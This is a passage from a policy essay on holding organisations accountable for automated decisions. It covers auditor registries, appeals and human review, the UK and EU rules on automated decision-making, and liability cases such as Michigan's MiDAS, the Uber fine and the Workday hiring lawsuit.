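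A California law of September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits within the law's scope. Auditors must not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and must not negotiate for a job with an organisation while auditing it. They must sign a statement that they followed the law, and may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. State-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these duties.

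An earlier draft would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from working for an organisation for twelve months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law does not mention either provision, or any right for auditors to see a vendor's system. It also describes nothing that would stop an organisation from choosing and paying its own auditor. The registry would make it easier to identify careless auditors and put them out of business, and New York's law does not do this.

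The registry also depends on other laws to require the audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier draft, defined a covered audit as one that another state statute requires. If the final version works the same way, an agency can avoid the registry by not having an audit, unless a statute requires one. The twelvefold rule might fall outside the registry anyway, as it may fall outside the EU's AI Act, because California's definition of artificial intelligence covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output.

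## Appeals and human review on request

An auditor who re-decides a sample of 500 refusals misses most of the people the agency wrongly refused. The woman with the overdue wages had a one in sixty chance of being in the sample, so her best chance of getting her money is to request a review herself.

### From a letter to a decision that somebody defends

When the software refuses her claim, nobody at the agency has formed a view about it. An appeal obliges somebody to form one.

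An applicant who is refused needs notice before she can appeal. The agency has to send her a letter that she will recognise as a refusal, with a deadline for challenging it and an address to write to. The letter must also give reasons she can check against her own circumstances. If she reads that the agency counted a payment of 2 March as her regular monthly wage, she can see the mistake at once.

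To challenge the refusal, she then has to write back before the deadline, explain that her employer paid her late and perhaps enclose a payslip. Like an auditor, the officer who reads her letter has to apply the statute, not the agency's own rules. On a fresh review, the officer decides the claim again, takes the payslip into account and can reach a different result.

If the officer still refuses, she is responsible for that decision, and a tribunal can ask her to explain it. The agency would have to argue that multiplying one late payment by twelve is a lawful way to measure a year's income, a rule nobody had previously needed to defend outside the agency.

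The woman also needs a remedy, meaning the benefit backdated to when it should have started and ideally compensation for the debts she ran up while waiting. If the tribunal only sends the claim back and the agency runs it through the same software, she will get the same decision.

An appeals system needs fewer staff than a review of every refusal because officers handle only the cases of people who ask. If 3,000 of the 30,000 refused claimants appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the agency needs three full-time officers. Spending half an hour on every refusal would take seven or eight. Each appeal gets four times as much of an officer's time, but no officer looks at the other 27,000 refusals.

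### Correcting 120 refusals out of 1,500

Suppose 10 per cent of the 1,500 wrongly refused people appeal and 80 per cent of them win. Of the 150 who appeal, 120 have their refusals corrected and 30 lose. Another 1,350 never appeal, so 1,380 people still don't have money they should have received.

Even perfect reviewers would help only 30 more people. If the agency could get 30 per cent of the wrongly refused to appeal, the existing reviewers would correct 360 refusals.

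Outsiders could not see any of this from the share of appeals that succeed. If none of the 28,500 rightly refused people appealed, the agency would report 150 appeals and an 80 per cent success rate, and a newspaper might conclude that the software was hopeless. If 10 per cent of them appealed and all lost, the agency would report 3,000 appeals and a 4 per cent success rate, and the minister might conclude that the software was excellent. In both cases, the software made 1,500 mistakes and the reviewers corrected 120.

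### Appeals in American health insurance

There are good figures on appeals in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. About 33 million members are in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the cover and require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The rest are in traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires prior authorisation for only a few services.

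*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, has figures for both.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 72,029 |
| Share of refusals that people appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly | 80.7% | 28.7% |
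| Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | About 9% | About 2% |

About 380,000 appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers succeeded, and some 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong is probably below the four-fifths found on appeal, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if only one in ten was wrong, that would be another 360,000 wrong refusals, nearly as many as the successful appeals.

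KFF warns that a successful appeal does not always mean the refusal was wrong, since the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Either way, the patient may have waited longer for treatment. Insurers decide these appeals themselves, so a hostile outside judge cannot explain the success rate. Centene refused 12.3 per cent of requests and then gave way in 95.5 per cent of the appeals. An insurer could save a great deal by refusing requests freely and paying only for patients who appeal, though the figures cannot show whether any insurer intends this.

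The figures for traditional Medicare are more troubling, because people appealed least where they had the best chance of winning. They challenged 19.6 per cent of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport and won about a quarter of those appeals. They challenged only 1.5 per cent of refusals for certain medical equipment, such as power wheelchairs and artificial limbs, and won nearly two-thirds. One innocent explanation is that suppliers can resubmit a refused request with better paperwork, which doesn't count as an appeal. Even so, an official who looked for faults by counting appeals would have examined the ambulance refusals first.

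None of these figures separates refusals by software from refusals by people, so they are evidence about appeals in general. The distinction is becoming more important because in January 2026 Medicare began testing technology such as AI for prior authorisation in six states, for services it considers vulnerable to fraud. KFF gives no appeal figures for traditional Medicare after 2022, because later government reports appear to count a broader range of cases. Without comparable figures, it will be hard to tell whether patients in those states have become more or less likely to challenge a refusal.

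### The people who do not appeal

There is far less evidence about why people don't appeal. *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, by the medical billing company Sun Knowledge, cites an earlier KFF survey in which many people did not understand their cover or know how to file an appeal. Patients' temperament can't be the whole explanation either, because appeal rates vary too much between insurers. In 2024 people challenged 1.6 per cent of refusals by Kaiser and 19.9 per cent of those by CVS. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals, which may partly account for its low figure.

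Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar, and Terhi Esko, who trained as a sociologist, think that automation may make people less likely to appeal. They read all the statements that organisations and officials submitted on Finland's draft general law on automated decisions. According to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, hardly any were written from the citizen's point of view. Most dealt with good administration and the benefits of automation, and few assumed that citizens would understand the technology.

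Authorities learn about many of their mistakes only when somebody requests a correction, so they need citizens to find them. Koulu and Esko say this turns citizens into quality controllers, responsible for how the system works as well as for their own rights. Esko asks how people can know when to complain if they don't understand how the authority reached its decision. People also tend to assume that computers are correct and objective, so they may see less point in disputing a tax decision made by an algorithm.

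Koulu and Esko fear that complaints will fall, but they studied submissions to a legislature and did not count complaints. Their point about responsibility doesn't depend on whether complaints fall. The woman with the overdue wages would be doing unpaid work for the agency while short of money for rent. Koulu adds that people need to know how authorities operate as well as how to use computers. A 20-year-old who has never dealt with a benefits office may give up as easily as an older person.

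### Huq and the exam grades of 2020

Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision, or that they should have a right to appeal individually to a human. He argues this in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, using the example of school exams cancelled because of the pandemic in 2020. The International Baccalaureate estimated the grades of 175,000 students partly from data about their schools and earlier exams. England's exam regulator used a formula that relied on schools' past results to set grades for A-levels, the exams universities base their offers on. Students who had lost a university place wanted somebody to look at their work.

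Huq gives two reasons for caution about appeals. He says people who review the output of even a simple statistical tool tend to add more mistakes than they remove. Families with money and confidence are also more likely to appeal, and nobody appeals against a grade that is too high.

Suppose a formula marks 20 students at a wealthy school one grade too high and 10 students one grade too low. At a poor school, it marks five students one grade too high and 25 students one grade too low. In total, 60 students get the wrong grade. The wealthy school's students are 10 grades better off overall than they should be, and the poor school's students are 20 grades worse off.

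Suppose students can appeal and reviewers never make a mistake. Eight of the 10 underrated students at the wealthy school win their appeals, as do five of the 25 at the poor school. Wrong grades fall to 47, but the gap between the schools grows from 30 grades to 33. If another 20 students at the wealthy school appeal against grades they deserved, and sympathetic reviewers raise 15 of those grades, the number of wrong grades rises to 62, more than the formula produced on its own, and the gap grows to 48.

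The argument is strong for examinations because students compete for university places, and one student's undeserved A may take a place from another. It is weaker for housing benefit, because a confident claimant who wins her appeal leaves a timid one no worse off unless the money runs out. The agency would still correct its mistakes mostly for people who are good at writing letters. That is unfair, but leaving all 1,500 mistakes uncorrected would hardly be fairer.

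His claim about human review also applies less well to appeals than to routine checking. He relies on research that began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with statistical predictions. Clinicians did poorly when they worked from much the same information. But Meehl allowed that people should depart from a forecast when they know a rare and decisive fact. Someone who knows that a man has broken his leg, for example, should not accept a forecast that he will go to the cinema tonight. An appeal can supply such a fact. An officer who reads "these are last year's wages" does not need better judgement than the software to get the claim right, because she knows something it did not take into account.

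Huq's figures from Michigan also support his case less than he suggests. The state's MiDAS software wrongly labelled about 85 per cent of 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent. Staff who worked with the software made false accusations about 44 per cent of the time. That is about half the software's rate, though still dreadful, and Huq says it was not much better than flipping a coin. The comparison is rough because the staff may have had easier cases.

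He would replace the individual appeal with a challenge to the system. The challenge would examine whether the designers had tolerated a high error rate, which groups bore the errors, and whether the design was reasonable given the technology available. He thinks a compulsory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this better than individual lawsuits, because complaints give a distorted picture of who has been wronged.

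England got something like a systemic remedy. Within days of the results, after protests, the government gave students their teachers' estimates wherever those were higher than the formula's grades, without requiring anyone to appeal. Protest worked because a whole year group received its results on the same morning and could compare them. That is harder for people refused housing benefit, who get their letters on different days and seldom know each other.

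### Laws that offer review afterwards

Some lawmakers now want to replace prohibitions such as Article 22 of the GDPR with rules that allow automated decisions and let people request human review afterwards.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now generally let software make significant decisions, provided it tells people about those decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, calls this a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

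The old restriction still applies to sensitive data such as health records. An agency that decides disability claims would need each claimant's explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future minister could decide whether a refusal falls outside these rules when an officer had four minutes to make it.

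The Act lets the police withhold the four safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would obstruct an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who cannot appeal because he doesn't know about the decision therefore gets a review without asking. The Act doesn't require a review for a borrower who is refused a loan and never asks for one.

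Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must explain the particular decision, not just repeat its general privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the software identified. The reviewer should have the relevant data, consider new evidence, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. The organisation must normally act within one month, or three if the request is complex.

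The ICO also tells organisations to study the outcomes of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the software. The example agency would have a fair chance of finding the twelvefold rule this way if enough people with late wages appealed and one officer saw their files together. The ICO says that spot checks cannot replace review on request, because the affected person must be able to start the review. Review on request cannot replace spot checks either, because reviewing 150 appeals leaves out the 1,350 people who didn't ask.

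A claimant who uses these rights still deals with the organisation that refused her. The Act requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer may be a close colleague of the analyst who wrote the rule. According to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the ICO found that employers using automated recruitment did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions. The guidance went out for consultation in March 2026, and in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) the ICO promises a statutory code of practice later.

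California's privacy regulations generally require a business to let people opt out before it uses software for a significant decision. The business need not offer an opt-out if it clearly describes a way to appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, according to the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. National Law Review lists other exceptions, including one for software used only to prevent fraud and a conditional one for hiring. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* gives 1 January 2027 as the date when businesses must begin to comply.

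A company seems likely to offer appeals rather than let people opt out. An opt-out requires it to maintain a second procedure for everyone who uses it. With appeals, it has to review only the cases of people who have already lost and still have the energy to object, and the Medicare figures suggest that there will not be many of them. A rejected tenant can still have a person correct a mistake, but she can no longer avoid the software. The California rules apply to businesses, so they would not help a claimant challenge a state benefits agency.

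In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have clarified that the existing exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract applies even if a person could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at EDRi, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company could then justify automation merely by designing its service around it. People would have kept the right to ask for human intervention, and would have had to rely on it more often.

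The proposal seems to have stalled among the member states. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that a draft of their first compromise omitted the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among the main GDPR amendments, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the Council left the article alone. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so the question could return in the negotiations.

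### Reviewers outside the organisation

In many countries, benefits claimants who distrust the agency's own reviewer can go to an outside tribunal, whose orders bind the agency in that particular case. These orders may still have little effect on the system as a whole. Australian tribunals ruled against Robodebt in individual cases, but the scheme continued.

Online platforms decide many cases by software and, until recently, answered to hardly anyone for those decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about its decisions on posts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes about removed posts and suspended accounts to certified dispute bodies.

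| | Oversight Board | EU dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Meta pays through a trust and chose the first co-chairs | A national regulator certifies them, and platforms pay most of the fees |
| Caseload | 20 decisions by the end of 2021, from more than a million appeals | More than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 |
| Effect on the case | Binding on Meta | Not binding |
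| Power over the system | Recommendations that Meta must answer publicly but may decline | None, apart from reporting to the regulator |

In its first year or so, the Board decided about one appeal in 50,000, too few for it to serve as a remedy for the ordinary user. It chooses cases that raise wider questions. In one of its first, Instagram's software had deleted a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, which Meta's rules allowed for this purpose. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, criticising the lack of human oversight and recommending that Meta improve the software and tell users when automation had removed their posts. Meta later adjusted its detection so that people reviewed more of these posts before deletion.

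One appeal therefore helped many users who had never heard of it, and the woman with the overdue wages would want the same from hers. But the change required Meta's agreement. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later complained that it had done so hastily and outside its usual procedure. Evelyn Douek has complained that such a body concentrates on single posts while the company makes the larger choices elsewhere, which seems fair in this case.

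The EU dispute bodies take ordinary cases and charge users little or nothing. The European Commission has reported that they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Platforms must deal with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. The user chooses the body and the platform pays it for each dispute, so a body that often finds for users may attract more business, which could weaken its independence. The regulator can withdraw certification, which gives the bodies a reason to be careful.

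Neither arrangement would suit the example agency unchanged. An outside reviewer that heard one appeal in 50,000 would probably never hear one from this agency, and if the agency could ignore the result, the woman might win and still be unable to pay her rent. She needs a tribunal that can order payment. Someone must also be able to require the agency to answer when it keeps losing appeals over the same rule.

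### When software handles the appeal

An agency that saves money by using software to refuse claims will sooner or later consider using software to decide the appeals. If it reruns the same program on the same data, the woman's appeal is pointless. A different program that reads her letter and payslip could do better. It might well be better than a tired officer at recognising that the wages were overdue, and it would certainly be quicker.

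Several laws do not allow institutional accountability to replace a human decision-maker entirely, at least for the final decision. The British Act gives people a right to human intervention, and California's exception depends on a human reviewer. Under the Digital Services Act, qualified staff must supervise how platforms handle complaints about their decisions, and platforms may not rely solely on automated means. Finnish Customs, by contrast, needs an official only to reject a request for review.

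If software rejects an appeal against its own refusal, nobody at the agency has had to form a view or put her name to one. The woman has received two letters, and she still has no one to question unless she goes to a tribunal. A human reviewer who starts from the software's draft may not be much better. The reviewer is in the same position as the officer with four minutes per refusal, except that the file now contains a second machine-made reason to say no. Agencies could limit the software's influence by hiding its recommendation on the appeal until the reviewer has reached her own view.

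Claimants can also use software to write their appeals, as some American patients already do with their insurers. People who struggle with official letters may gain most from the help. Suppose it allowed half of the 30,000 refused claimants to send a competent appeal in a few minutes. The agency would receive 15,000 appeals instead of 3,000. At two hours each, it would need fifteen officers to handle them, twice as many as it would need to check every refusal for half an hour beforehand. It could hire them, spend less time on each appeal, or let software answer, which would be cheapest. Software would then be answering appeals written by other software, on questions such as whether an employer had paid a claimant late.

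## Liability of the organisation

If the woman with the overdue wages wins her appeal, the agency pays her the benefit it owed her. It does not normally compensate her for her bank charges, the money she borrowed or the weeks she spent expecting eviction, and it pays nothing to the 1,380 people whose wrongful refusals stand. Organisational liability would make the agency itself pay for such losses or punish it for causing them. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be morally answerable, but courts have long made organisations pay without settling that question.

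### What somebody has to prove

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for the wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The person harmed need not sue the employee, and can sometimes win without saying which member of staff was at fault. But somebody on the staff must have committed a legal wrong. No official refused the woman's claim, so she would have to show that the analyst was careless in reading the statute, or the tester in choosing two hundred claimants with steady salaries. Her case fails if a careful analyst could have made the same mistake.

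She may lose even if the analyst was careless. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, an English case from the 1980s, the Court of Appeal held that an officer who had refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, partly because the man could appeal.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose kettle explodes must pay for the burns however carefully it made the kettle. The injured person has to prove only that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Article 82 of the GDPR comes close to this, and it covers financial loss and distress. The claimant must prove that the organisation infringed the regulation and that the infringement harmed her. The organisation then avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible. The regulation requires personal data to be accurate, so the woman could argue that the agency infringed it when the software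 attributed to her a yearly income she never had. A court might answer that the agency had recorded the payment accurately and merely misread the housing statute.

The state may also owe public-law damages for violating a constitutional right or breaking some other public duty. Countries differ widely on this. In England an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, so a court could strike down the refusal without compensating the woman for her bank charges.

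A regulator can fine an organisation without a claimant. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that a regulator imposing a GDPR fine must show that the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, but need not identify a person who did so. This avoids the problem of many hands. The woman would not have to prove anything, but she would receive no money because the fine goes to the state.

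### When a precaution pays

Lawmakers also hope that liability will make organisations careful. Take an organisation that looks only at its budget. It will adopt a precaution if

*s* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is the harm the precaution would prevent, *s* is the share of harm that the organisation has to pay for, and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the claimant 2,000. The example agency's 1,500 wrongful refusals then cause harm of 3 million a year. Better testing and a proper audit would cost 500,000 and halve the errors, preventing 1.5 million of harm, three times their cost. But if the agency compensates only the 120 people who win their appeals, 8 per cent of those it wrongly refused, halving the errors saves it only 120,000 in compensation.

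| Share of the harm that the agency compensates | What the precaution saves the agency | Net effect on its budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 120,000 | −380,000 |
| 20% | 300,000 | −200,000 |
| One third | 500,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 750,000 | +250,000 |
| 100% | 1,500,000 | +1,000,000 |

The precaution pays for itself once the agency compensates a third of the harm. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, could raise compensation to that level. So could paying each successful claimant more than she lost. If only 8 per cent of those harmed ever succeed, the agency would have to pay each of them about 8,300 for the precaution to pay for itself, and 25,000 to bear the full cost of its mistakes. A legislature seems very unlikely to approve payments that large.

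The formula also leaves out the benefit, which the agency keeps whenever it wrongly refuses somebody. Suppose the benefit is worth another 2,000 a year. Halving the errors means paying it to 750 more people, which raises the cost of the precaution from 500,000 to 2 million. Without the precaution, each of those 750 people who won a claim against the agency would recover 4,000, for a total of 3 million if all of them won. The precaution therefore saves the agency money only if more than two-thirds of them would have won.

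The formula also fits public agencies poorly because an agency's director does not keep the money she saves. Bad publicity or a sense of duty may influence her more than the budget does. The calculation shows only that she cannot count on the finance department to argue for the precaution.

### Forty thousand fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used fraud-detection software called MiDAS, whose error rate Huq compared with that of the agency's staff. The system cost 52 million dollars, according to Bridge Michigan, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists raising revenue among the state's reasons for adopting it. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS generated fraud accusations against about 40,000 people. The agency's own study found that about 93 per cent of the determinations were wrong. Huq's figure of 85 per cent appears to come from a later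 and larger review, and would still mean that about 34,000 of the accusations were false.

One of the accused was Grant Bauserman, who had drawn unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, that he had misled it, and that he owed $19,910 with penalties and interest. He protested in time through the agency's website. The state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its accusations "null and void" and then returned his money.

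Teddy Broe, who joined the suit, had not seen the accusation against him because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. It took his tax refunds too, and at first rejected his appeal as late. According to the complaint, the agency's questionnaires did not tell people why it suspected them. The state later acknowledged that no person had checked the computer's conclusions.

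Both men had their money back by the end of 2015 or soon afterwards, but the courts still had to decide whether the state owed them anything for having taken it without proper notice or a hearing. The agency first argued that they had sued too late, and an appeal court agreed in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed this in 2019, holding that the six-month deadline ran from the seizure of the money and not from the first notice. The ruling still excluded a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, who had missed the deadline counting from either date. The agency then argued that the state constitution gave nobody a right to damages.

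In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under the state constitution. The majority reasoned that a right must be enforceable to be a right. Damages are unavailable if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied in this case.

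The majority also held that the state is vicariously liable for its agents' wrongs, much as an employer is. An influential opinion in a 1987 case would have made the state liable only for wrongs that carried out an official policy or custom, but the majority dropped this limit. Dropping it may matter less for wrongs done by software than for those done by people, since a rule built into a program looks very much like a policy, and the appeal court had already treated the agency's practices as one.

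Justice Viviano's dissent raises the serious objection that only the legislature can create a right to damages. He adds that the majority's test gives legislators little guidance, because a remedy is adequate only if it resembles the one the court would have devised. Justice Welch, who joined the majority, thought a remedy could be adequate without being perfect. If she is right, a legislature could limit damages for automated decisions by giving people proper notice, a hearing and a refund. That would be a good exchange for claimants, provided the notice reached them.

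Other Americans may have no such claim. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court had just closed off most such claims under the federal constitution.

The state settled for $20 million in October 2022. Attorney General Dana Nessel called the sum fair compensation, although she had campaigned on the agency's "egregious act" and then appealed the case to the state's highest court (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Because the case never went to trial, no court made the agency explain how it came to let MiDAS issue accusations unchecked.

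WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers received 9,989 submissions from people who thought they might qualify, and that just over 3,000 people were to receive money. That is about 9 per cent of the 34,000 false accusations, close to the example agency's 8 per cent. The figure may understate the share of the harm that the state made good, because the agency may have returned other people's money earlier, as it did with both lead plaintiffs. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those they could represent within the limits set by the Supreme Court, and that the state legislature had set aside the money in September 2022. If the agency's own budget did not bear the cost,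 its share *s* was close to zero.

It is hard to say whether the case made the agency more careful. In the State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the agency's director welcomed the settlement and admitted that the suit had shown the limitations of its computer system. But during the pandemic, while the agency was still fighting Bauserman, it ordered workers to repay benefits before it had determined whether they had protested or appealed in time. That led to another class action and a settlement fund of 55 million dollars, described in the State of Michigan's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Even facing the threat of paying for MiDAS, the agency had evidently not learned to settle a dispute before collecting the money. However, it had not yet paid anything for MiDAS, and the pandemic had overwhelmed unemployment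 offices with claims.

### The fine on Uber

In 2020 a French human rights association complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and on 17 August 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros. As the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no person had taken part in these decisions, which abruptly cost drivers their income, and that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers.

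Uber disputes much of this. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Divided among those drivers, the fine comes to about 6.5 million euros each. That figure overstates the fine per affected driver, since the case covered 2018 to 2022 and included suspended drivers as well. The authority calculated the fine from turnover, not from drivers' lost earnings. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of 44.5 billion euros, against a legal maximum of about 1.78 billion.

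Uber broke the regulation by letting software alone suspend drivers without a legal basis and by not properly informing them. The authority did not have to show that any suspension was wrong, because a system that never suspended an honest driver would have broken the same rule. A fine on these grounds therefore gives a company a stronger reason to add human reviewers than to reduce mistakes. In National Law Review, a law firm warns that nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to satisfy the regulation.

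Fines can nevertheless supply the missing incentive. At 8 per cent compensation, the precaution fell 380,000 short of being worthwhile for the example agency. If a regulator had a one in twenty chance each year of catching the agency, and the precaution removed that risk, a fine of more than 7.6 million would make the precaution worthwhile. This works only if the regulator fines the agency for its errors, and it may not be allowed to fine the agency at all, because the GDPR lets each EU country decide whether its public bodies can face fines.

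None of the 825 million goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, says it is preparing a class action for compensation. A final decision against Uber would help the drivers prove an infringement, but each would still have to show the loss the suspension caused.

The decision is not final, and Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Rijo reports that three earlier Dutch fines on the company also remain unresolved. Fines announced by European regulators are often reduced or overturned after years of appeals, so the cost of these suspensions to Uber may not be settled until the 2030s.

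### Suing the supplier

The example agency may have bought the twelvefold rule from a software company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

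These rules would suit the woman with the overdue wages, but they do not cover her kind of loss. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its preamble says that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. A refused benefit is pure economic loss. If the refusal had caused diagnosed depression, she might have a claim, but she would have to persuade a court that an income rule can make software unsafe.

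In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped claimants in cases based on fault. They would still have had to show that somebody had breached a duty of care, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that the breach caused what the system did. National law would have determined which kinds of harm counted, and these could have included financial loss and discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

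In the United States, job applicants are trying to hold a supplier liable under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and received only rejections. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one arrived in the middle of a weekend night, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

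Derek Mobley's main argument against Workday is disparate impact, meaning that its hiring software disproportionately rejects members of protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. He must first establish that federal anti-discrimination laws cover Workday. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly count as the employers' agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

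On 22 June 2026 the judge refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case. Lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that California's discrimination law can protect applicants who live elsewhere, because they allege that Workday designed, trained and operated its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. A disability claim based on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment also survives, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

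These rulings concern whether the case may proceed. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that the tools look only at qualifications, that they don't make hiring decisions, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

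The last of these replies matters because an employer that leases the tool often cannot inspect it, so a rejected applicant may find that the employer and the supplier each relied on the other. If the court ultimately accepts that Workday acted as the employers' agent, applicants could bring one case against the company whose tool screened them all, instead of one against each employer. The supplier, which can change the software, would then pay for a larger share of the harm. A court can also order Workday to hand over the data, whereas the public cannot see the results of a New York bias audit if the report is unpublished.

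### Whether punishment hides mistakes

Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, argues that prosecuting people for mistakes does not prevent accidents. A serious failure usually happens only when several causes combine, and a trial tends to reduce them to the faults of one or two people. In research on British train companies, front-line staff were reluctant to report incidents to their superiors because they expected blame.

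The legal scholar Hanne Hirvonen applies this research to automated decisions by public bodies. Writing while Finland was preparing its 2023 law, she saw a risk that officials who might face prosecution would not talk openly about their errors and near misses. Fining the organisation instead may only move the problem, because it can lead to a long legal dispute and draw attention away from the fault. Hirvonen asks whether accountability could focus less on punishment and more on sharing lessons and compensating people. She found the draft of the EU's AI Act disappointing in this respect because it required reports of serious incidents mostly to help regulators supervise suppliers, and gave other users little opportunity to learn from them.

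The example agency's figures support her. If the agency does not disclose the twelvefold rule and its other faults, it pays 240,000 in compensation to 120 people. If its quality controller traces all 1,500 wrongful refusals and the agency compensates everyone, it pays 3 million. A quality controller who understands this has a good reason to leave the faults out of his monthly report.

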